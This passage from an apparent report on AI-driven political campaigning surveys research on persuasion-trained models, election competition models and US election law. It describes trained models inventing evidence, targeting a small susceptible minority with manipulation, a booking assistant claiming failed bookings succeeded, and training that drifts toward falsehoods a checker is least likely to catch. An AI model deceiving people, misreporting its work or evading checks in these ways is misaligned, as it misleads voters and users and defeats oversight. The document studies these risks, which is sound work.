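Teaching the models to recognize fabrications did not help either. They learned to identify invented evidence almost perfectly but used about as many improper tactics as before. A model that can recognize fabrications can still use such tactics if they are rewarded.

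Changing the reward worked best. Wei and colleagues had another AI model check each argument and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every improper tactic it found, the same amount as the reward for raising the juror's probability of guilt by 30 percentage points. The number of improper tactics fell by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model. With GPT-5.4-mini's examples as a starting point, it fell by 72.1% and 60.5%.

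Training improved the models' persuasiveness less when it included the penalty. With the penalty, it increased their effect on the juror by 27.3% and 26.0%, or by 31.0% and 48.5% if they had started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples. The original training, without a penalty, had increased it by about 76% and 132%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and starting points differed, but the gain was clearly much smaller for honest systems. A campaign that trained its system to be honest would have to accept a similar loss without knowing whether its opponent had done the same.

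A penalty also works only as well as the checker. Suppose a false claim gains *g* points of support, the checker catches it with probability *d*, and each one caught costs λ points of reward. The false claim still pays if:

*g* > λ × *d*

If a false text gains Marsh two points and the penalty for being caught is ten, the system will avoid it when the checker catches 80% of such claims, because the expected penalty is eight points. If the checker catches only 10%, the expected penalty is one point, and the false text still gains a point on balance. Training therefore pushes the system toward the falsehoods that are hardest to detect. The Old Bailey results are consistent with this, since the penalty reduced coercive tactics, which are visible in the wording, more than it reduced distortions of the evidence.

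The AI checker was reasonably accurate. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 arguments agreed with 95% of them, including verdicts on models trained with the penalty. But its task was easier than a campaign checker's would be, because it could compare every claim with a short list of evidence. Marsh could do the same by adding approved facts to the list of commitments that her software checks messages against.

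Factual checks would not restrain the system's tone. Wei and colleagues count appeals to fear, guilt and anger as acceptable tactics, along with pressing people to decide quickly. A system could pass every factual check and still learn to write frightening texts if those win the most votes.

### Singling out susceptible people

If only a few voters would believe a false claim, the system can send it to just those voters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train one on customers' thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and the rest rewarded it for good advice.

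Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions, encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call these people gullible. The reward favored this personalization because a model that gave everyone the same answer would have scored lower.

The same could happen on a campaign's voter list. Marsh's system might learn that warnings about clinic closures work only on people who have mentioned an illness. It might then send Mrs. Hale a false warning because she asked about the bus to the dialysis clinic. The earlier experiments on personalization don't rule this out, because they measured average gains, and a tactic that works on 2% of people barely changes an average.

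Rare manipulation would also be hard to catch. If 2% of the system's texts were manipulative, a press officer who read 50 chosen at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Common tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to reveal it when Williams and colleagues tried them. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training. A campaign would have to check the texts sent to particular groups, especially people whose records suggest they are ill, isolated or easily frightened.

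In another setting, the model inferred users' opinions from their questions about political issues. It already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree strongly even with extreme views. A campaign chatbot rewarded for replies or friendly ratings could learn the same behavior. It might tell one voter that Marsh shares her anger about immigration and another that Marsh shares his sympathy for migrants, without changing either vote.

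Some remedies made the manipulation less visible instead of stopping it. Williams and colleagues also trained a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed. Users marked it down for admitting this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of their trips instead. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a campaign false confidence.

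These users were also simulated, and they rewarded bad advice according to rules the researchers wrote. The experiments show that a model can find and exploit a susceptible minority if one exists, but not how many voters would respond to manipulation or whether a campaign's data would identify them.

### What would change with real voters

The closest evidence from people comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, which was trained on real changes of opinion. Using it made downloadable models slightly less accurate, a far smaller change than at the Old Bailey. But the reward model only selected among replies, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it can write things it would not have written before.

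In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested a model's persuasiveness on 835 Americans, who read texts on 10 political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. The researchers started with a version of Llama that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites to remove its remaining refusals. Further training on persuasive arguments made its texts 73% more effective at changing opinions. A final stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, produced no measurable further gain. The researchers did not check whether the texts were true, so the study cannot show whether the more persuasive texts were less accurate.

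Training directly on real voters would be expensive. El and Zou's method needed 1,024 contests between speeches. If Marsh surveyed 2,500 people about each speech, it would need 5.1 million answers, which would cost about $12.8 million at $2.50 each. Even then, a speech that was really half a point better would win only about 64% of the time. A campaign would therefore be tempted to train on simulated voters or on replies, even though both are weak proxies.

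Real voters could punish false claims in ways that the simulations left out. A newspaper might report that Marsh's figure of 40 buses is false, and some of her supporters might then desert her. But if her system surveys people three days after each text and the story appears three weeks later, the reward for the false text will already have shaped the model. To learn from the backlash, the system would have to survey recipients again after the correction reached them and trace the lost support to the false claim.

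## Competition between campaigns and escalation

In their essay, reprinted in Scientific American as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, Fung and Lessig imagine the other party answering Clogger with a similar machine called Dogger. They argue that competition would make such systems almost irresistible, that consultants might see using them as a professional duty, and that no candidate would give one up while the opponent kept one.

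A stronger claim is that rival systems would drive each other to extremes. It combines four loops that can run separately:

- Spending: each campaign spends more because the other does.
- Adoption: one campaign uses a system, so its opponent gets one too.
- Content: each campaign answers the other's most effective attack with a stronger one.
- Learning: voters' reactions to one round of messages become training data for the next.

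Only the content and learning loops change what voters read, so two campaigns could buy systems and double their budgets without any message becoming more extreme.

### Spending more for the same odds

Economists have a standard model of contests in which rivals spend money to win a single prize. If Ellen Marsh spends *x₁* and her opponent spends *x₂*, then:

Marsh's chance of winning = *x₁ʳ* / (*x₁ʳ* + *x₂ʳ*)

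The number *r* sets how much a lead in spending matters. If Marsh spends 30 and her opponent spends 25, her chance of winning is 54.5% when *r* is 1 and 59.0% when *r* is 2.

Let *V* be what winning is worth to each candidate, in the same units as the spending. Each candidate keeps spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit of expected value. For Marsh, that happens when:

*rV* × *x₁ʳ⁻¹x₂ʳ* / (*x₁ʳ* + *x₂ʳ*)² = 1

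If the candidates are alike, they spend the same amount *x*. The left side then shrinks to *rV*/(4*x*), so each spends:

*x* = *rV*/4

With *V* = 100, each side spends 25 when *r* is 1 and 50 when *r* is 2. The odds are even in both cases, as they would be if each side spent only 1. When *r* is 2, the two campaigns together spend everything the prize is worth. (The formula fails above 2, because each side would then spend more than its even chance of winning is worth.)

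If AI makes every dollar twice as persuasive for both campaigns, nothing changes in this model, because the doubling cancels out of the formula. More persuasive messaging escalates spending only if it raises *r*, the advantage of outspending the opponent. Message testing could do that, because it helps campaigns with larger budgets more. Better automated fundraising could also escalate spending by giving both sides more money.

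Voters' limited attention works against escalation. A text costs only a few cents, but a person who already gets five political texts a day may stop reading all of them, and each extra text then gains less for either side. Voters may also learn to resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a modest lesson about AI helps them do so.

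Two estimates of how television ads affect presidential votes depend on the gap between the two sides' advertising, so by these estimates, ads that each side matched would make no difference to the result. During the 2020 race, Newsday reported that Joe Biden's side had aired 5,301 more ads than Donald Trump's in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, in about five weeks. It estimated that such a lead might be worth half a point of the vote if it lasted until Election Day. In 2000, George W. Bush's campaign ran twice as many ads in Florida as Al Gore's. In Pavlus's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, the economist Jörg Spenkuch says that without this lead, Bush would have lost about 2% of the vote relative to Gore, and would therefore have lost the presidency.

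*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found much larger effects in elections below the presidential level. If the same is true of AI messages, the pressure to outspend an opponent would be stronger in Marsh's race for governor than in a presidential race.

### Why both sides might buy a system

The contest model also shows how adoption can leave both campaigns worse off. Suppose *r* is 1, a system makes a campaign's spending 1.5 times as effective, and buying it costs 5. A candidate's payoff is the chance of winning times 100, minus everything the campaign spends.

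| Who has a system | Marsh's chance | Each side's spending on messages | Marsh's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only Marsh | 60% | 24 | 31 | 16 |
| Both | 50% | 25 | 20 | 20 |

Marsh gains by buying a system first (31 instead of 25). Her opponent then does better by buying one too (20 instead of 16). Their odds are then even again, so neither has gained anything from the 5 that each spent.

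This reasoning requires only that campaigns believe the systems work. In Fung and Lessig's scenario, the race between Clogger and Dogger depends on what campaign managers think. Managers have little evidence to judge by, since vendors publish reply rates instead of persuasive effects and many clients keep their use of AI secret. A winner's consultants can credit the software whether or not it helped, which may speed up adoption, but the lack of evidence also gives sceptical managers a reason to wait.

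A campaign without AI would struggle to catch up by copying its rival's methods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them but did not become reliably more persuasive. Voters' dislike of AI outreach, however, gives a campaign a reason not to adopt it. If that dislike were strong enough, Marsh could gain more by promising that a person would answer every text than by using AI.

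Earlier campaign methods spread over several elections, partly because specialist firms began to sell them. Obama's staff ran their own message experiments in 2012, and by 2020 dozens of campaigns had bought such tests from Swayable. AI texting seems to be spreading faster, since Convos had about five times as many clients by July 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Some vendors work for only one party, so one side could keep an advantage for an election or two even if the other side knows about the method.

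### Whether opposing messages cancel

Most experiments on AI persuasion let one side argue unopposed. In the US study by Lin and colleagues, nobody talked to both the pro-Harris and the pro-Trump AI, so the study can't show what happens to a voter who hears from both. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points. If each AI had talked to the same number of the other side's supporters, the average across both groups would have moved about 1.2 points toward Harris. The effects may therefore not cancel exactly even when both campaigns use AI equally.

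Research on AI debate comes closer, because the same person hears both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, one AI adviser argued for an answer the researchers picked at random. In others, two advisers argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either of them.

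People changed their answers in 35–38% of sessions with one adviser and in 24–28% of sessions with two, so the opposing arguments partly cancelled each other out. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers but fell slightly with one, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people began with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AIs. Accuracy did not improve with a single AI advocate (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

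An opponent can thus protect voters from false claims, but these experiments had two advantages that elections lack. The questions had right answers, whereas nobody can check whether late buses matter more than rent. And every participant in a debate heard both sides, at equal length and in one sitting. In an election, Mrs. Hale might get ten texts from Marsh and none from Marsh's opponent, because his system rated her as not worth contacting. If the two systems targeted different people, each voter would hear from only one campaign, even if both campaigns sent the same number of texts.

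### Attack and answer

Campaigns already choose attacks by measuring what voters care about. In October 2026, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together planned $4 million of ads against four Republican House members, according to *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026). The group's polls had found that voters were more worried about attempts to block state AI regulation than about data centers. All four members had voted in 2025 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on such regulation. People ran this cycle of polling and advertising, but a vote-optimizing system could repeat it every few days, testing replies to each new attack.

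The content loop would lead to extremes only if more extreme messages kept winning, and the evidence for that is weak. Hewitt and colleagues found that negative ads were not consistently more persuasive than others, and decades of research on attack ads and turnout have produced conflicting results. The attack on the four House members was about a specific recorded vote, and their best answer might have been an explanation or a change of subject instead of a harsher attack. A harsh message can also put off people in the middle, which lowers the score of a system rewarded for votes. This effect is weaker when the system can send the message only to people who will like it.

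A campaign also cannot answer an attack it does not know about. Television ads are public, but Marsh's opponent cannot read her assistant's private conversations with voters. He might learn of her arguments when voters ask his assistant about them, though by then many others may have believed them. This privacy slows the exchange of attacks and makes false ones safer to use.

Researchers could measure whether an exchange between two rival systems becomes more hostile. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025) used AI to study 18 million tweets from 19 countries. Researchers could use the same approach to track the two systems week by week if they could get the private messages.

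### A game of accurate and misleading messages

How truthful the messages are depends on each campaign's incentives as well as on the AI systems. Suppose Marsh and her opponent each choose between accurate and misleading messages. If only one of them misleads voters, that candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%. If both do, each candidate's chance is 50% again.

A campaign that is caught now also faces a penalty, as bad for it as losing 20 percentage points of its chance of winning. The expected penalty is 2 points if the risk of being caught is 10%, and 10 points if the risk is 50%. In each cell of the table, Marsh's payoff comes first.

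| Messages | No penalty | 10% risk of being caught | 50% risk of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only Marsh misleads | 56, 44 | 54, 44 | 46, 44 |
| Only her opponent misleads | 44, 56 | 44, 54 | 44, 46 |
| Both mislead | 50, 50 | 48, 48 | 40, 40 |

Without a penalty, misleading voters raises Marsh's odds from 50 to 56 if her opponent is accurate, and from 44 to 50 if he misleads them too. The same is true for him, so both mislead. Their odds are then the same as if both had been accurate, so the campaigns have no reason to agree on a truce, and all the harm falls on voters. El and Zou similarly argue that companies that deploy AI usually leave the public to bear the social harm.

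With a 10% risk of being caught, both campaigns still mislead voters, but each ends up with 48 instead of 50, so both would gain from an agreement to stop. With a 50% risk, accuracy is the better choice for Marsh whatever her opponent does (50 beats 46, and 44 beats 40). The better choice changes at a 30% risk, where the expected loss from being caught (30% of 20, or 6) equals the gain from misleading voters.

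The penalty may also depend on what the other campaign does. If voters care less about lies when both campaigns tell them, the expected penalty might be 10 points for a campaign that misleads alone but only 3 for each when both do. Two outcomes are then stable. If both campaigns are accurate, neither gains by misleading voters. If both mislead, each gets 47, and a campaign that switched to accurate messages would get 44. One election in which both campaigns mislead voters could therefore lead them to keep doing so, even after years of accurate messages.

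Rival systems could help with enforcement. Marsh's opponent has more reason than anyone to expose her false claims, and an AI could check each of her public statements within minutes. However, it can check only the messages it has access to. If Marsh moved her least accurate claims from television to private texts, she might bring the risk of being caught back below 30%.

### What simulations have tested

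*Moloch's Bargain*, the best-known simulation of competing models, did not measure escalation. El and Zou trained each model in a single pass through separate contests, each between two of the model's own speeches. No model trained against a rival that then trained in response, so escalation between models could not have caused the rise in populist language and added numbers.

In the study, most of the advantage from training disappeared when both sides had trained, as the contest model would predict. Llama trained with text feedback won 54.9% of the simulated votes against its untrained version, but only 51.6% against the version trained by rejection fine-tuning. For Qwen, the figure fell from 53.0% to 50.7%. Both trained versions still used more populist language than the untrained one.

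A model can become less truthful even without a rival. The models that Wei and colleagues trained to act as Old Bailey prosecutors learned to invent evidence although they faced no defence lawyer. A defence lawyer might have made this less effective by exposing the inventions. Competition between campaigns could therefore lower the number of false claims if rivals answer them, or raise it if rivals copy them.

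Other simulations let AI agents respond to one another. In *ElecTwit* (2026), two candidates and 16 voters, all played by AI, use a social media platform for a simulated day of nine hourly steps, then vote or abstain. This allows time for an exchange of attacks, but with only one vote, the simulation cannot show how candidates learn from one election to the next.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) has a design better suited to that question. Its agents elect a manager every five rounds. The incumbent defends their record, and all the candidates give speeches and can privately offer deals to individual voters. The researchers also log what agents say they will contribute to the group, to compare it with what the agents do. A similar design could show whether promises grow or become less honest from one election to the next, but agents sharing tokens in a small group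 differ greatly from an electorate.

To test escalation directly, researchers would train one model to beat another, then train the second to beat the new version of the first, and repeat this for many rounds, counting false claims and attacks after each one. They would also need a comparison model trained for just as long against an opponent that never changed, to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of more training.

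It would also matter whether the systems practice on real people or simulated voters. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate. It also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance might explain. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges playing people of particular backgrounds were more accurate after a debate than real people were. If simulated voters respond less to rebuttals than people do, two systems that practice on them will underestimate how many votes false claims could lose.

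In real campaigns, the learning loop also depends on how long the data stay useful. A vendor that serves 50 campaigns can combine their results and begin the next election with more data than any newcomer. But lessons from one election may not hold in the next, and a rival's new arguments can make old data misleading even before then.

### Whether competition divides voters

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what leaders would do if AI made public opinion cheap to change. A leader in the model needs majority support to carry out a policy but may want the opposite policy later. An evenly divided public is most useful to such a leader, because a small push in either direction produces a majority. A leader without a rival therefore never moves opinion away from an even split, and cheaper persuasion produces that split faster.

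If the public is evenly divided, a rival who takes power next can sway it as easily as the current leader can. Suppose moving 15% of the public costs as much as the policy is worth. If the leader raises support to 66%, the rival would have to move 16% to bring it back to half, which would cost more than the policy is worth. Competition can therefore give leaders a reason to build broad agreement. But as persuasion gets cheaper, leaders need more support to deter a rival. Kunievsky finds that AI could increase or reduce polarization when two sides compete.

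In the model, polarization means closeness to an even split, so a country of moderates divided 50–50 counts as fully polarized. The model is therefore weak evidence about whether people's views become more extreme. It also covers leaders who alternate in power rather than campaigns trying to win one election.

AI persuasion can also bring people closer together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with representative samples of Americans in which chatbots reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine and immigration. In the first experiment, the reduction was 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. However, a campaign would use AI to bring people closer together only if doing so won it votes.

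### When one side has the better machine

Fung and Lessig feared that a race between Clogger and Dogger would go to whichever candidate had bought the more effective machine. The winning content would have come from software with no political ideas, so in their view a machine would have won the election. The new president could then pursue the party's policies, though these might have had little to do with how people voted, or adopt whatever the machine predicted would win the next election.

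The usual reply is that equally good systems cancel each other out. In the contest model, suppose voters like Marsh enough to make each dollar she spends 1.5 times as effective as her opponent's. If both candidates have equally good systems, she keeps that advantage, and her chance of winning is 60%, the same as if neither had a system.

This reply addresses only the fear about who wins, but Fung and Lessig also objected to where the messages come from. Two equally capable systems could leave each candidate's odds unchanged and still choose every promise that voters hear. Human consultants also pick messages because they test well, as the ads about AI regulation show, so the difference is partly one of degree. A candidate who sets her own commitments and makes the system keep to them retains more control than Fung and Lessig's president would.

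The reply also fails when one campaign has a better system than the other. In the table on adoption, the candidates were identical except that only one had a system, and that candidate won 60% of the time. Both sides can rent a leading model, so larger gaps may come from the data, testing and staff around it. They may also come from the choice of model, since Chen and colleagues found that some leading models persuade better than others.

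Cheap AI would not automatically help poorer candidates. Suppose *r* is 1, Marsh has 10 to spend and her opponent has 20, so her chance is 33%. If AI doubles the effect of every dollar for both, the effective amounts are 20 and 40, and her chance is still 33%. If AI instead gives each campaign free work that would have cost 20, the amounts become 30 and 40, and her chance rises to 43%. AI therefore narrows the gap when it replaces something that only the richer side could afford, such as a team of skilled writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that AI could similarly help small charities and grassroots groups, but also that the best-funded groups could gain most.

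These systems could favor either incumbents or challengers. Incumbents usually find it easier to raise money, and those who used a system in their last race start with a record of how the same voters responded. A challenger is less well known, so voters' opinions of her may be easier to change, for better or worse. Incumbents also have voting records, which give a rival's system plenty of true material for attacks. No experiment has compared AI persuasion for incumbents and challengers.

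Even two campaigns with identical access would depend on the company that supplies their model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that developers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a model readily defended Marsh's rent policy but softened every argument for her opponent's, he would be paying for a model that worked less well for him than for her. He might discover this only if he tested the model on both sides' positions before signing the contract.

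## United States election law

No US law covers a vote-optimizing system as a whole. Older laws cover parts of it, such as who paid for a message, how it reached a voter's phone and whether it frightened people away from the polls. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the lawyer Matthew Shapanka found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, which leaves campaigns with rules "written for other problems".

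Federal campaign finance law covers only races for president, the Senate and the House. Ellen Marsh is running for governor, so she has to follow her state's campaign finance law instead. Federal law on phone calls still applies to her.

### Who paid, and who shares a vendor

If Marsh were running for the US Senate instead, her committee would have to include a "paid for by" notice in its ads and mass emails. An outside group would have to include one in its ads and add that no candidate had authorized them, but neither notice would have to mention AI.

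Personalization could weaken this rule. A committee's emails need the notice once it sends more than 500 that are substantially similar. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the federal rules, treats letters and calls as similar if they differ only in details such as the recipient's name, job or town. But an AI could write 10,000 emails with different arguments and wording, and the campaign could claim that no 500 of them were alike. The FEC also advised a company in 2002 that short political texts did not need the notice because they had so little room. It is unclear whether longer texts need it.

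Committees also report whom they pay. Marsh's report would list payments of more than $200 to a texting company, with the date and purpose. It generally would not list what that company paid an AI developer, and it would not show what reward the campaign had chosen.

A harder question arises when two clients use the same system. An outside group can raise and spend unlimited sums on a federal race only if it acts independently of the candidate. If the two coordinate an ad, the law treats its cost as a contribution to the candidate, which is subject to strict limits. Sharing a vendor is legal in itself. Under the FEC's common-vendor test, it points to coordination only if three things are true:

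1. The outside group hires the vendor to create, produce or distribute its message.
2. Within the previous 120 days, the vendor did certain kinds of work for the candidate, such as polling, choosing audiences or writing ads.
3. The vendor uses or passes on information about the candidate's plans or needs, or information from its work for her, and this information is material to the group's message.

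A shared reward model could meet the third condition without anyone passing on a secret. Suppose Marsh's tests show that bus texts move voters under 40, and the vendor adds the results to its reward model. If the model then picks bus texts for an outside group that supports her, the vendor has used her campaign's information to shape the group's message.

Vendors usually protect themselves with a firewall, a written policy that bars the staff who serve one client from sharing information with the staff who serve the other. This policy doesn't prevent information from passing between clients through a model trained on both clients' data. The vendor could train a separate model for each client but would lose the benefit of pooling their results.

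Even then, the test covers only "public communications". In 2024 the FEC advised a Texas group that its paid door-to-door canvassing was not a public communication, so the group could plan it with candidates. If the FEC took the same view of one-to-one AI conversations, a campaign and its allies could share everything the system learned from those conversations.

### The federal ban on impersonation

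In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC for a rule confirming that its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deceptive AI content. According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the commission received more than 2,000 comments and decided against a new rule. It instead issued guidance confirming that the existing ban applies whatever technology people use.

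That ban is narrow. In *Statement re REG 2023-02*, the FEC's then chairman Sean Cooksey cited a law firm's comment that it "is not a general false statements prohibition." A candidate or the candidate's agent may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. A Senate campaign would break the first rule if its system texted voters in the opponent's name that he was dropping out. It would break neither rule by writing, in its own name, that he had cut 40 late buses when he had cut 14.

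During the 2026 campaign the FEC could not enforce even this ban. It needs four commissioners to act, and its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) says it had lacked that number since May 1, 2025. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that two members of the House asked the FEC for help with AI chatbots in July 2026, but it had only two commissioners left. The law stayed in force, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases.

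The Federal Election Commission may soon regain its quorum. The Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two Republican nominees who would bring the commission to four members (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). They would inherit more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Enforcement takes four votes, so both Republicans and both Democrats would have to agree.

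### Why a call needs consent and a text often doesn't

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them or there is an emergency. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ban applies to campaigns as well as businesses. People who get an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully, so 10,000 calls without consent could cost a campaign at least $5 million.

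The ruling became less secure in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided, in a case about junk faxes, that judges in private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's reading of this law. A judge could still agree that an AI voice is artificial, since that is the natural meaning of the words.

Texts have no voice, so the relevant part of the law is the one that requires consent for calls and texts to mobile phones from an autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a man sued because Facebook kept texting him security alerts about an account he did not have. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a device is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers, so a campaign that texts people from a voter list is not using one.

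The law therefore treats the same message differently depending on whether it arrives by call or text. Marsh needs Mrs. Hale's consent for an AI to phone her and talk about her bus, but generally not for it to text her the same thing and keep up the conversation for a month. The national Do Not Call list does not protect her either, because it covers sales calls, not political ones. Mobile carriers have stricter rules, but these are conditions of service that the carriers can change.

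### Disclosing that the sender is an AI

California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closest to regulating a campaign chatbot. It bans anyone from using a bot to communicate online with a person in California if they intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

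The law has two large gaps. It requires proof of an intent to deceive, so a campaign that merely leaves out the disclosure may not break it. It also defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and apps, which probably excludes ordinary text messages. The Wisconsin assistant introduced itself as virtual, so it would have met the disclosure standard anyway.

Disclosing that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but neither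 label significantly changed how far their opinions moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

These were single messages about policies, from a source with nothing to gain. A label that names the sponsor might do more, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, AI disclaimers on political ads lowered people's opinion of the candidate who ran them, so candidates have a reason to avoid labels even if the labels do not protect voters.

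### Political lies and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court upheld an appeals court ruling that reversed the conviction of a California water board member who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Six of the nine justices found the law he had broken unconstitutional, though for different reasons, and rejected the government's argument that false statements as such have no protection. The dissenters argued that lies like his have no value and do real harm. The government can still punish fraud, defamation and perjury, which involve more than falsehood alone.

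California tested how this applies to AI with AB 2839, a 2024 law against deceptive audio and visual media about elections. It covered realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received one could sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case.

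California argued that fakes can deceive voters or keep them at home, as the New Hampshire calls were meant to do, and that fakes spread too fast for the government to correct. It compared the law to existing bans on defamation and fraud. It also pointed out that satirists could publish whatever they liked if they labeled it.

The challengers replied that the law punished speech for its viewpoint, since a fake that flattered a candidate remained legal. The label would have filled the whole screen in many of their videos. They also argued that fact-checking and crowd-sourced notes on social media could correct fakes without censorship.

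Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but he struck down AB 2839. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) says the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. It also objects that the law let almost anyone sue over harm that was only likely, whereas defamation law protects people who have suffered harm. The order finds the law too vague as well, because a video that offends some voters may win over others. When Mendez asked whether the law covered Kohls's video, the state's lawyer took no position.

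The injunction protects only the people who sued. Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as one limited to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting.

A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to act against deceptive election content. The same court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked the law because it conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. California has appealed, and the challengers defended the AB 2655 ruling in a March 2026 brief, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

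Laws in other states have had mixed results:

| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hawaii | A federal judge struck down its ban on deceptive election media in January 2026 |
| Minnesota | An appeals court left its deepfake ban in force in February 2026, during a lawsuit |
| Montana | A federal judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking its deepfake law in September 2026 |

The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Hawaii judge, like Mendez, found that the law discriminated by content and speaker. The Minnesota decision gives such laws only limited support, because the court did not have to decide whether the ban was constitutional. It refused to block the ban because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

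A dispute in Montana concerned mailers that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. State law bans AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The day before the federal court hearing, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The judge decided the case anyway and ruled for the committee behind the mailers, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

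Even a deepfake law that survives a court challenge would do little about a system that sends plain text. AB 2839 covered only audio and visual media, so it would not have applied to a false sentence about late buses. Marsh's opponent could sue for defamation but, as a candidate, would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. If the system made up the number and nobody at the campaign read the text, the opponent might be unable to prove that anyone had such knowledge or doubts. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because he had not shown that the company was at fault.

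The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Challengers to the state laws in California, Hawaii and Montana relied on the First Amendment, which would limit a similar federal law in the same way.

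### Lies about how to vote

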